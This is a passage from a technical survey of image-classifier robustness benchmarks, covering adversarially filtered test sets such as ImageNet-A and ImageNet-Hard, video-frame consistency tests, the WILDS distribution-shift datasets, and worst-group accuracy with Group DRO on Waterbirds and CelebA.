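on the filtered set, and the curve above the bend has a slope of 1/(1 − a). With a = 0.9, the slope is 10, which is close to what Taori and colleagues saw. The match shouldn't be taken too seriously, because ImageNet-A's pictures did not come from the ImageNet test set and its filter was stricter.

Real models don't share all their mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, there would be no bend, and the weak model would get about 80% on the filtered set too. The actual scores are much closer to those in the example. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it still got only 2.2% on ImageNet-A. So most of the mistakes the filter selected come from the architecture and the training data rather than the randomness of one training run.

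### From 2% to 90%

The filter model scores about zero because of the selection rule. It would do so on any pool of pictures, even if the next model could classify them easily. Taori and colleagues cite SWAG, an adversarially filtered language test of common sense, as a precedent. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

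ImageNet-A stayed difficult for longer than that, but models now score highly on it too. The final version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues already reported 28.2% accuracy for DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a newer design without convolutions) trained only on ImageNet. *DINOv3* reports 81.7% for DINOv2, 84.6% for SigLIP 2, 86.9% for the DINOv3 model and 89.0% for PEcore, each with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models without any training on ImageNet's labels. The smaller PEcore scored 90.2%, which matches the estimate for the graduate students.

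ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet and only 6% on ImageNet-A, so ImageNet-A initially looked much harder. The four large models from *DINOv3* now score 6 to 15 points higher on ImageNet-A than on ObjectNet. ObjectNet's confusable classes and wrong labels may explain some of this gap, but the initial scores were a poor guide to which test would stay difficult for longer.

### Does anything else help on ImageNet-A?

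Hendrycks and colleagues also tried several training methods on ResNet-50, starting from the 2.2% baseline.

| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Training against adversarial examples | 1.7% |
| Adding images repainted in the style of artworks | 2.3% |
| AugMix (mixtures of altered images) | 3.8% |
| CutMix (pasting parts of images into others) | 7.3% |
| Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled images | 11.4% |

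Training on repainted images helps a lot with synthetic corruptions, yet it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. This is evidence against a general robustness that covers both edited and unedited pictures. But ResNet-50 is the least favourable network for this test, because the filter chose pictures that it gets badly wrong. A method could noticeably improve ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and still leave its ImageNet-A accuracy near zero. Changing the architecture helped more, and Res2Net-152, a modified ResNet, reached 22.4% without extra data.

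Training on ImageNet-A itself didn't work either. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of the images stayed below 2% accuracy on the other 20%. Evidently the images share no simple feature that a network could learn from 6,000 examples.

Many ImageNet-A pictures show a small object near the centre. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, enlarged each picture and gave ResNet-50 only the middle, which raised its accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Any change to the input should bring some gain, because the filter selected pictures that the model gets wrong at the usual scale. But retraining ResNet-50 raises its accuracy by only about two points, so this selection effect cannot explain most of the improvement. ObjectNet has the same bias, which fits Borji's finding that cropping helps there. A model could therefore improve on both tests partly by getting better at recognising small objects,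 without getting better at recognising unusual ones.

### A different filter gives a different ranking

Taesiri and colleagues also built a test set, ImageNet-Hard, using a much stronger filter, a version of the caption-matching network CLIP. They pooled pictures from ImageNet and six of its variants, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and their own version of ImageNet-C. They ran CLIP on each picture at 324 combinations of zoom and position, and kept it only if CLIP misclassified it every time. People then removed ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, leaving 10,980.

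The table compares four models on the two filtered sets, using the scores that Taesiri and colleagues measured.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (ResNet-50 as filter) | ImageNet-Hard (CLIP as filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |

ResNet-50 comes last on ImageNet-A and CLIP comes last on ImageNet-Hard, both behind even AlexNet, because each model's own errors were used to select the images in that set. These rankings are therefore not evidence that AlexNet is more robust than either model.

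Leaving the filter model out of the comparison isn't enough, because similar models share its mistakes. All 68 models that Taesiri and colleagues tested from OpenCLIP, an open family of CLIP-style networks, scored below 16% on ImageNet-Hard. EfficientNet-L2, which has a different design and works on much larger images, scored 39.0%. Likewise, ViT-B/32 wasn't used to build ImageNet-A, but it was trained on the same kind of data as the networks that were. CLIP's lead of over 60 points probably reflects a real advantage, but its size depends partly on which models were used to select the images.

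The choice of filter model also affects how many examples remain. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used models of different strengths to apply a milder kind of filtering to four language tests. Stronger models left fewer questions on two of the tests, but on the other two the number left mostly did not track the model's strength, so a stronger filter model doesn't simply produce a smaller and harder version of the same set.

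Filtering also concentrates wrong labels. In the earlier example, suppose ten of the 1,000 photographs have a wrong label and the filter model disagrees with all ten. They make up 1% of the pool but 10% of the filtered set, so a model that classified every image correctly would score only 90%. This is why the students' final check of ImageNet-A matters. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard's labels remain wrong after their own checks.

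### Neighbouring video frames

Neighboring video frames provide near-copies of an image without any editing. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) used them in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* to test whether a classifier stays correct when an image barely changes. They took one random frame, called the anchor, from each video in two existing collections, along with up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side.

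A dog can turn its head or a camera can swing away in 0.3 seconds, so four trained annotators compared the anchors with their neighbours, one pair at a time. They rejected pairs with the wrong label or a significant change in motion, background or blur, and kept about 81%.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Source | ImageNet-Vid | YouTube-BB |
| Anchor frames | 1,109 | 2,030 |
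| Approved pairs of anchor and neighbour | 21,070 | 36,827 |

The score, called pm-k for "plus or minus k frames", uses the worst frame near each anchor:

acc(pm-k) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all b in Sₖ(aᵢ)

Here n is the number of anchors, aᵢ is an anchor with label yᵢ, and Sₖ(aᵢ) is the set of approved frames at most k frames away. The loss L is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. If a model gets 19 neighbours right and one wrong, the maximum is 1 and the model gets no credit for that video. The formula has the same form as the one for adversarial robustness, except that the maximum is taken over a set of real frames instead of all small pixel changes.

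With k = 10, accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor → worst frame | YTBB-Robust: anchor → worst frame |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on JPEG compression | 68.8% → 53.2% | 62.3% → 45.7% |
| ResNet-152, also trained on frames from the same source | 84.8% → 70.2% | 92.9% → 84.7% |

Shankar and colleagues report median accuracy drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The YTBB-Robust figure does not match their full results, where the median is about 15 and only three of 60 models lose less than 11 points. Training on JPEG-compressed images, which might have helped with video compression artefacts, did not shrink the drop on either set. Networks trained against adversarial examples lose somewhat less but start from lower accuracy.

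The worst-frame rule can lower a model's score substantially even when mistakes are rare. Suppose a model gets each frame right 99% of the time, independently. It gets 20 frames in a row right with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so its score drops by 17 points. Real mistakes cluster, so this example exaggerates the effect. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) instead tested models on frames a fixed distance from one they had classified correctly, and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% over 0.3 seconds. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the metric. The worst-frame score seems more relevant to a system that may act on any single frame, and the average seems more relevant to a system that can combine many frames.

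The human review doesn't explain much of the drop, since it reduced the figure for ResNet-152 by less than two points on each set. Each model is tested on its own worst frames. This avoids the problem in ImageNet-A, where one network's errors determine the pictures for all the others, but two models with the same score may have failed on different images. Shankar and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed set, taking from each video the neighbour that the most models got wrong. The drop was smaller but still substantial. Those frames are hard for the networks of 2019, so a fixed set could age in the same way as ImageNet-A.

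## Data from real deployments: WILDS

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, is built around practical jobs for classifiers, including finding tumours in tissue slides and identifying animals in wildlife photographs. ImageNet and its variants instead use everyday photographs and a general list of classes, which don't match any particular job. Unlike ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, WILDS also includes training data from several labelled sources, so researchers can use it to compare training methods as well as finished models.

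### A mixture of domains

Koh and colleagues describe all the data for a task as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or cameras. Each domain has its own fixed distribution of labelled images, and a shift changes only how much each domain contributes. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training, and the usual goal is a low average error on them. When only the proportions change, which is called subpopulation shift, researchers usually try to lower the error on the worst domain. Some tasks combine the two. For example, a model for satellite images may need to work in future years and on every continent, including those with few training images.

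During training, the algorithm can use a label showing which domain each image comes from. A domain's distribution never changes in this framework, so a hospital that buys a new scanner would count as a new domain. The framework also leaves out feedback, such as fraudsters changing their behaviour in response to a fraud detector.

### Choosing the datasets

Each dataset had to meet three criteria. First, the shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models. Second, the task, the score and the split between training and test data had to resemble a real application, which Koh and colleagues judged with experts in each field. They give the example of training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night, which would fail this criterion because any sensible developer would include night-time photographs in the training data.

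The third criterion was that the task be solvable. No model can handle every possible change, so the training data cover several domains and come with domain labels. A method could use these to learn which features vary between hospitals.

Ten datasets made it into the benchmark, and four of them are image classification tasks.

| | Domains | Training data | OOD validation data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
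| iWildCam | camera traps | 243 cameras, 129,809 images | 32 cameras, 14,961 images | 48 cameras, 42,791 images |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | 3 hospitals, 302,436 images | 1 hospital, 34,904 images | 1 hospital, 85,054 images |
| RxRx1 | laboratory batches | 33 batches, 40,612 images | 4 batches, 9,854 images | 14 batches, 34,432 images |
| FMoW | years and world regions | before 2013, 76,863 images | 2013–2015, 19,915 images | 2016 onwards, 22,108 images |

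The other six datasets involve molecules (OGB-MolPCBA), wheat heads in field photographs (GlobalWheat), toxic comments (CivilComments), wealth estimates from satellite images (PovertyMap), product reviews (Amazon) and code completion (Py150). CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that some papers list as part of WILDS, isn't one of the ten.

### iWildCam: new camera traps

A model for iWildCam classifies photographs into 182 classes, one of which is "empty" because about 35% of the photographs show no animal. Photographs from different cameras vary in lighting, angle, vegetation, colour and the species that appear. A model can therefore learn to associate a background with the species common there, which doesn't help at a new site.

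The main score is macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. For each species, precision is the share of photographs given that label that really show the species, and recall is the share of the species' photographs that the model finds. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 80% precision and 40% recall on ocelots would have an F1 of 53% for that species. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species. A model that labelled every photograph "empty" would be right about 35% of the time but have a macro F1 below 1%.

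Standard training gave a macro F1 of 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. Ordinary accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, so the drop seems to be mostly on uncommon species. Macro F1 was higher on the new cameras used for validation than on those used for testing (37.4 against 31.0), but accuracy was lower (62.7% against 71.6%). This is partly because the two groups of cameras captured different species and different shares of empty photographs.

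The labels also limit how well any model can do. When a camera takes a burst of photographs, some ecologists give every frame the same species label, even those taken after the animal has left.

### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small square patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The model must predict whether the centre of each patch contains any tumour tissue. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. Half of the patches in every split show tumour.

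Accuracy was 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the test hospital. Earlier research on similar slides had found that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, which changes its colour. Koh and colleagues chose the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive as the test hospital, so the drop is probably larger than it would be at a typical new hospital. Accuracy was 84.9% at the validation hospital, although they also used that hospital to decide when to stop training.

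The 93.2% may also overstate accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals. It was measured on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the model had already seen tissue from those patients.

### RxRx1: a new laboratory batch

The biotechnology company Recursion grew human cells in small wells, treated them with short pieces of RNA that each suppress a particular gene, and photographed them under a microscope. The model must identify the treatment from the photograph, choosing among 1,139 classes. Recursion ran the same experiment 51 times, and the images differed from batch to batch even though it carefully controlled temperature, humidity and chemical concentrations.

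Accuracy was 29.9% on new batches, compared with 39.8% when the training data included some images from those batches. Simply removing the differences between batches could also remove useful information. For example, a richer growth medium makes cells multiply, but a change in the activity of a growth gene can do the same, so correcting for the medium could hide the gene's effect.

An accuracy of 29.9% is far better than guessing, which would be right less than 0.1% of the time, but it is also far below the best possible result. In a competition on an earlier version of the dataset, the top entrants were almost always right. They had larger images with six colour channels instead of three, and they combined two photographs of each well. They also exploited the fact that the treatments always appeared in the same four groups, a trick that would not help with a truly new experiment.

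### FMoW: later years and different regions

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The test images are more recent than the training images, and the score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions.

| Region | Accuracy on images from before 2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
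| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Average accuracy fell by only 6.7 points, from 59.7% to 53.0%, but accuracy in Africa fell by 37 points. Testing only on older images would not have revealed this problem, because Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy on those images.

A shortage of African training images can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania also had few images and still had the highest accuracy in the later years. Koh and colleagues suggest that Oceania's infrastructure looks more like that of regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed more over the period. Africa also has a different mix of classes, with far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than elsewhere. Koh and colleagues checked whether a satellite sensor introduced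 in 2014 caused the problem, but accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping when the sensor came into use.

### How large is the gap?

The size of a drop depends on the score used as a baseline. The easiest comparison, called train-to-train, tests the same model on held-out data from the training domains. But a drop from that baseline to the OOD score may reflect harder domains rather than the shift itself. In GlobalWheat, for example, the training images come from Europe, and wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others. Densely packed wheat heads are harder to pick out, even for a model trained on such fields.

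A fairer comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data. Ideally, a second model would be trained entirely on the test domains, but these rarely have enough labelled images. Koh and colleagues therefore use a mixed-to-test comparison where they can, putting some data from the test domains into the training set and testing on the rest. If accuracy rises a lot, the model's unfamiliarity with those domains was a large part of the problem.

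| | Gap, train-to-train | Gap, mixed-to-test |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 points | 11.9 points |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 points | 9.9 points |
| FMoW, worst region | 26.0 points | 16.3 points |

On FMoW, the gap shrinks by about ten of its 26 points, which suggests that the later images are inherently somewhat harder to classify. On RxRx1, the gap grows because the new batches contain fewer cells of the type that models classify least accurately, which had hidden part of the drop in accuracy.

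The smaller Camelyon17 figure is probably too low, because the researchers moved only one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, to leave enough for testing. Adding that slide raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. For iWildCam, they used only the train-to-train comparison. They had divided the cameras at random, so the old and new cameras should be about equally difficult.

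The same check is hard to do on most ImageNet variants because they have no training images of their own. This is partly why it was hard to tell how much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 came from harder images.

### CORAL and IRM

The domain labels in WILDS were supposed to help researchers train better models. Koh and colleagues tried two established methods for domain generalization, CORAL and IRM, which both add a penalty to the loss used in standard training:

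average loss on the training images + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Both penalties discourage the network from relying on things that vary between domains.

CORAL compares the features that the network computes just before its final answer. For two domains with mean features μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂, the penalty is essentially

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

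If slides from one hospital are pinker, a network that carries the pinkness through to its last layer will have different mean features for that hospital and be penalized for the difference. This penalty is a weakness when domains differ in content, because the features for a camera that records mostly turkeys should not match those for one that records mostly impalas.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to differ but requires the same final classifier to be best in every domain. If 90% of cows stand on grass in one region and 60% do in another, the best weight for green pixels differs between the regions, so IRM penalizes using them. A cow's shape is equally informative in both regions, so the network can use it without a penalty.

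Neither method reliably beat standard training. The table gives the OOD test score on each image classification dataset, using its own metric.

| | Standard training | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 |

CORAL improved on standard training only on iWildCam, where its weakness should have hurt its performance most. Group DRO, which concentrates on the domain with the highest loss, did not beat standard training on any of the four datasets. Across all ten datasets, these methods clearly succeeded only on CivilComments, where CORAL and IRM did well because the researchers' code showed the network more examples from small groups.

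The comparison slightly favours standard training because Koh and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate for it and reused them for the other methods, adjusting only the penalty strength λ. But on Camelyon17 and FMoW, the smallest λ they tried worked best for both penalties, which suggests that stronger penalties would have been worse. On the molecule dataset, the penalties kept the models from fitting even the training data well.

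Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion with DomainBed, a set of tools for comparing domain generalization methods under the same conditions. They found that specialized methods had no consistent advantage over carefully tuned standard training. Many of DomainBed's datasets have only a few, very different domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. WILDS has more realistic shifts and often many more domains, so the two results together are fairly strong evidence that unsuitable data doesn't explain either one. Methods designed for a specific shift may still help, such as varying the stain colours in the training slides.

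### Random seeds and validation data

A network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the images vary randomly between training runs. On Camelyon17, this randomness has a large effect on test accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of its accuracy at the test hospital was 6.4 points.

Suppose two methods are equally good and researchers train each one three times. With the same spread, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

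√(6.4²/3 + 6.4²/3) ≈ 5.2 points

One method would then lead by at least five points by chance about a third of the time. With ten runs each, this would happen about one time in twelve. The WILDS leaderboard therefore requires ten seeds for Camelyon17 and three for most other datasets. Given this variation, CORAL's deficit of almost 11 points on Camelyon17 is probably real, while IRM's deficit of six is less certain.

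Researchers also have to decide which data to use for choosing a model's settings. They can hold out images from the training domains or use a separate domain. On Camelyon17, the choice had these effects:

| Data used to choose the settings | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7% | 65.8% |
| A fourth hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

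The settings that looked best at the training hospitals did worse at the new one. On iWildCam and FMoW, using new domains for validation improved results by only about one point. On DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead got better OOD results with validation data from the training domains. Koh and colleagues think the number and variety of domains may explain the difference. Results on one new camera trap are a reasonable guide to results on another, but results on cartoons may not be much of a guide to results on photographs.

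The results on Camelyon17 also differ from the linear trend on ImageNetV2, where models that were more accurate on the old images were nearly always more accurate on the new ones. Teney and colleagues (2022) showed that ID and OOD accuracy can be inversely related on real datasets, including Camelyon17. They argued that earlier studies could miss this because of which models they compared. Researchers who keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy may discard the ones that would have done best at a new hospital.

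### Shifts that caused no drop

Koh and colleagues also examined several datasets that they left out of WILDS. One was BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They trained models to identify which kinds of object appear in an image, then tested them on images from different drivers, locations, weather conditions and times of day, and found no substantial drops in performance. Other researchers had found drops on the same images when models had to locate or outline the objects, so whether a shift is harmful can depend on the task as well as on the images. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, many of the shifts Koh and colleagues tried, such as changes over time, caused only modest drops.

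Another dataset shows how easily one can mistake a difference between groups for the effect of a shift. It records people whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict who had one. The researchers, who oppose both the policy and any model to improve it, used the data only as a case study. They set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of all weapons. Of the White pedestrians it flagged, 36.2% had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged.

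Although this looks like a subpopulation shift, Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. When the researchers trained a model only on Black pedestrians, the figure for that group was essentially unchanged at 13.1%. Because more data from the group did not help, they suspect that the records are less informative for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing.

WILDS only includes datasets with a large drop, so we can't use it to estimate how often real shifts are harmful. Its average drop describes shifts that researchers already knew to be damaging. To estimate how common such shifts are, researchers would have to list deployments before measuring any drops and then report all of them. The selection in WILDS is still milder than in ImageNet-A, because the researchers selected whole datasets instead of individual images.

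### Unlabelled data and changes over time

A hospital considering a model usually has plenty of slides, even if nobody has labelled them. The original Camelyon17 collection includes 950 slides without tumour annotations and 50 with them. In 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which adds unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets. They tested several ways of using this data, including self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. These methods had only limited success, so the lack of data from new domains wasn't the only obstacle.

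FMoW is unusual within WILDS because its test images were taken later than its training images. This kind of shift is particularly hard to prepare for because nobody can collect future images in advance. Yao and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for it called Wild-Time, which has five datasets, including a version of FMoW, and covers tasks such as classifying news and predicting patients' outcomes. They tested 13 existing methods and found that performance fell by about 20% on average from the training period to later years.

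### Recent results

More recent work has reported large gains on some of the WILDS data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, replaced the ordinary classifier with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture. Theirs learns how probable a picture is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label:

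predicted label = the y with the largest P(x|y) · P(y)

A diffusion model can classify a tissue patch by predicting the noise that has been added to it, once assuming that the patch contains tumour and once assuming that it doesn't. After repeating this with different noise, it picks the label that gave the smaller average error. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once stain colour separates most of the training patches, whereas the diffusion model has to account for the whole patch, including the shape of the cells. The disadvantage is that it must process each image many times for every class, and FMoW has 62 classes.

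| | Standard training | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, ID accuracy | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Camelyon17, OOD accuracy | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW, ID accuracy | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| FMoW, OOD worst-region accuracy | 27.5% | 35.8% |

On FMoW, the diffusion classifier did better on both old and new images, and its score on the new images was about what you would expect from its higher accuracy on the old ones. On Camelyon17, it may have gained some extra robustness, but Li and colleagues note that the results are noisy.

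These scores aren't directly comparable with the original WILDS baselines. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, while the original FMoW baseline started from a network trained on ImageNet. They also chose settings using only data from the training domains. On Camelyon17, standard training with settings chosen this way scored 65.8% in the original study and 78.3% in theirs. The 12.5-point gap between these baselines is as large as the improvement they report for their method.

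Some papers use the WILDS test data with a different training set. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) tested a network designed to handle images rotated by quarter-turns. It beat an ordinary network by 2.25 points on Camelyon17, but both were trained on PCam, an older collection of patches from only two hospitals. The result is evidence about that design, but it doesn't belong in a ranking of models trained on the three WILDS hospitals.

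In *EarthShift* (2026), Doerksen and Kerner tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on images of the Earth for adaptation to many tasks. Across 11 satellite-image tasks and five types of shift, including new places, periods and sensors, the models did around 20% worse out of distribution. Architecture, size and training strategy made little difference. General vision models, and even networks trained only on the task itself, were about as robust as the geospatial ones.

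*RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark of defects in satellite images, criticizes such tests for changing several things at once, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to one cause. As with wheat, the second dataset in a pair may also be harder in itself, in which case part of the 20% isn't due to the shift.

Simulating damage avoids both problems because it alters the same images in known ways. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added clouds and other disturbances to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 pre-trained networks. Pre-training on images of the Earth again made models no more stable than pre-training on ImageNet. This method therefore showed no benefit in either synthetic or natural tests, but that is weaker evidence than a gain in both would be.

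Lehmann and colleagues also measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, which they say *EarthShift* does not report. On clean images from two of the datasets, the average mismatch was about 2 percentage points, both for general networks and for those pre-trained on images of the Earth. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 25 points for the general networks and 44 for the others. At the worst cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence answers let nearly all answers through.

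## Subgroups within the data: worst-group accuracy

WILDS scores FMoW models by their accuracy in the worst of five world regions, because the average hid most of the collapse in Africa. Any average can hide a failure like this. If a group g makes up a share p_g of the test pictures, then

average accuracy = Σ p_g · acc_g

A group with 1% of the pictures can therefore lower the average by at most one point, even if the model gets every one of them wrong. Worst-group accuracy ignores the shares and takes the lowest score:

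worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc_g

A group is usually a combination of a class and some other attribute, such as cows on sand.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known test of this kind, to find out whether a model relies on the bird or the background. Its images combine birds cut out of CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds appear on land backgrounds.

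The table uses the training counts in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on robustness without group labels. The last column is for a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Correct from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1,057 |
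| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 4,555 (95.0%) |

This classifier knows nothing about birds, yet it is right 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Some papers swap the two kinds of bird. For example, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists 3,498 waterbirds on water. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, describe the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which matches the table above.

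In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on land and half on water, so the groups that are rare in training have enough pictures to measure their accuracy. The background-only classifier would get 50% on these sets. When reporting average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data to match the training mix. An average of 97% on Waterbirds is therefore a weighted figure, not the share of test pictures that the model got right.

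Waterbirds is a synthetic test because its images are composites. CelebA, the other standard test, uses unedited portraits of celebrities. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person has blond hair, and defined the groups by hair colour and gender. The 162,770 training pictures include 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women, and only 1,387 of blond men.

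The shortcut in CelebA is less obvious than the one in Waterbirds. Only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model that used gender alone would do best to guess "not blond" for everyone. But gender helps when the hair colour is unclear, and a model that uses it this way will miss many blond men.

### Group DRO

Standard training minimizes the average loss, so 56 pictures out of 4,795 barely affect it. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes the loss on the group with the highest loss.

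To derive the objective, suppose the test data can mix the training groups in any proportions q₁, …, qₘ. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a network with weights θ. The loss on the mixture is Σ q_g L_g(θ). A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term if all the weight is on one group. The worst possible mixture therefore consists entirely of the group with the highest loss:

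max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ) = max over g of L_g(θ)

Training for the worst mixture then means solving

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

An obvious method would be to find the worst group at every step and train only on that, but jumping between groups can make training unstable. Group DRO keeps a running weight q_g for each group and changes it gradually. Each step works like this:

1. Pick a group g at random, pick a training picture from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
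2. Replace q_g with q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ), then divide all the group weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
3. Update the network: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ.

Here η_q and η_θ are step sizes, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The derivative of Σ q_g L_g with respect to q_g is L_g, so the algorithm makes the mixture harder by adding the most weight to the groups with the highest losses. The exponential keeps all the weights positive.

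For example, suppose four groups start with weights of 25% each and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. With η_q = 0.1, updating each group once raises the weight of the hardest group to 28%. After ten rounds with the same losses, its weight would be 66%. In practice, its loss would fall as the network trained on it more, so its weight would grow more slowly.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the method converges if the loss is a convex function of the weights. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the evidence for convergence in that case is experimental. The method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

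### Memorized pictures

Group DRO did not work well at first. A ResNet-50 can fit all 4,795 Waterbirds training images perfectly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. The training loss is then near zero even in the worst group, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. But the network may have memorized those 56 images without learning anything that helps it classify new ones.

The remedy was stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried increasing the penalty λ‖θ‖² on large weights, raising λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. They also tried stopping training after one pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy.

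| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Standard training, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Standard training, one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
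| Group DRO, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With strong regularization, the network can no longer fit every training image, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Standard training fits the rare group poorly. Even on the Waterbirds training set, it classified only 35.7% of that group correctly with the strong penalty, while group DRO classified at least 97.5% of every group correctly. Group DRO's average accuracy was about the same as standard training's on Waterbirds and two or three points lower on CelebA.

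In Sagawa and colleagues' table, Group DRO with the usual settings does no better than standard training on CelebA but gains 17 points on Waterbirds. Their description of it as no better than standard training is therefore wrong for Waterbirds.

They also added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group. Small groups are easier to memorize, so their training loss understates their test loss by more. With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell by about three points.

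### Balancing the groups

Drawing training images from every group equally often can achieve much of this gain without a new objective. Sagawa and colleagues also tested this method on Waterbirds. After tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for standard training.

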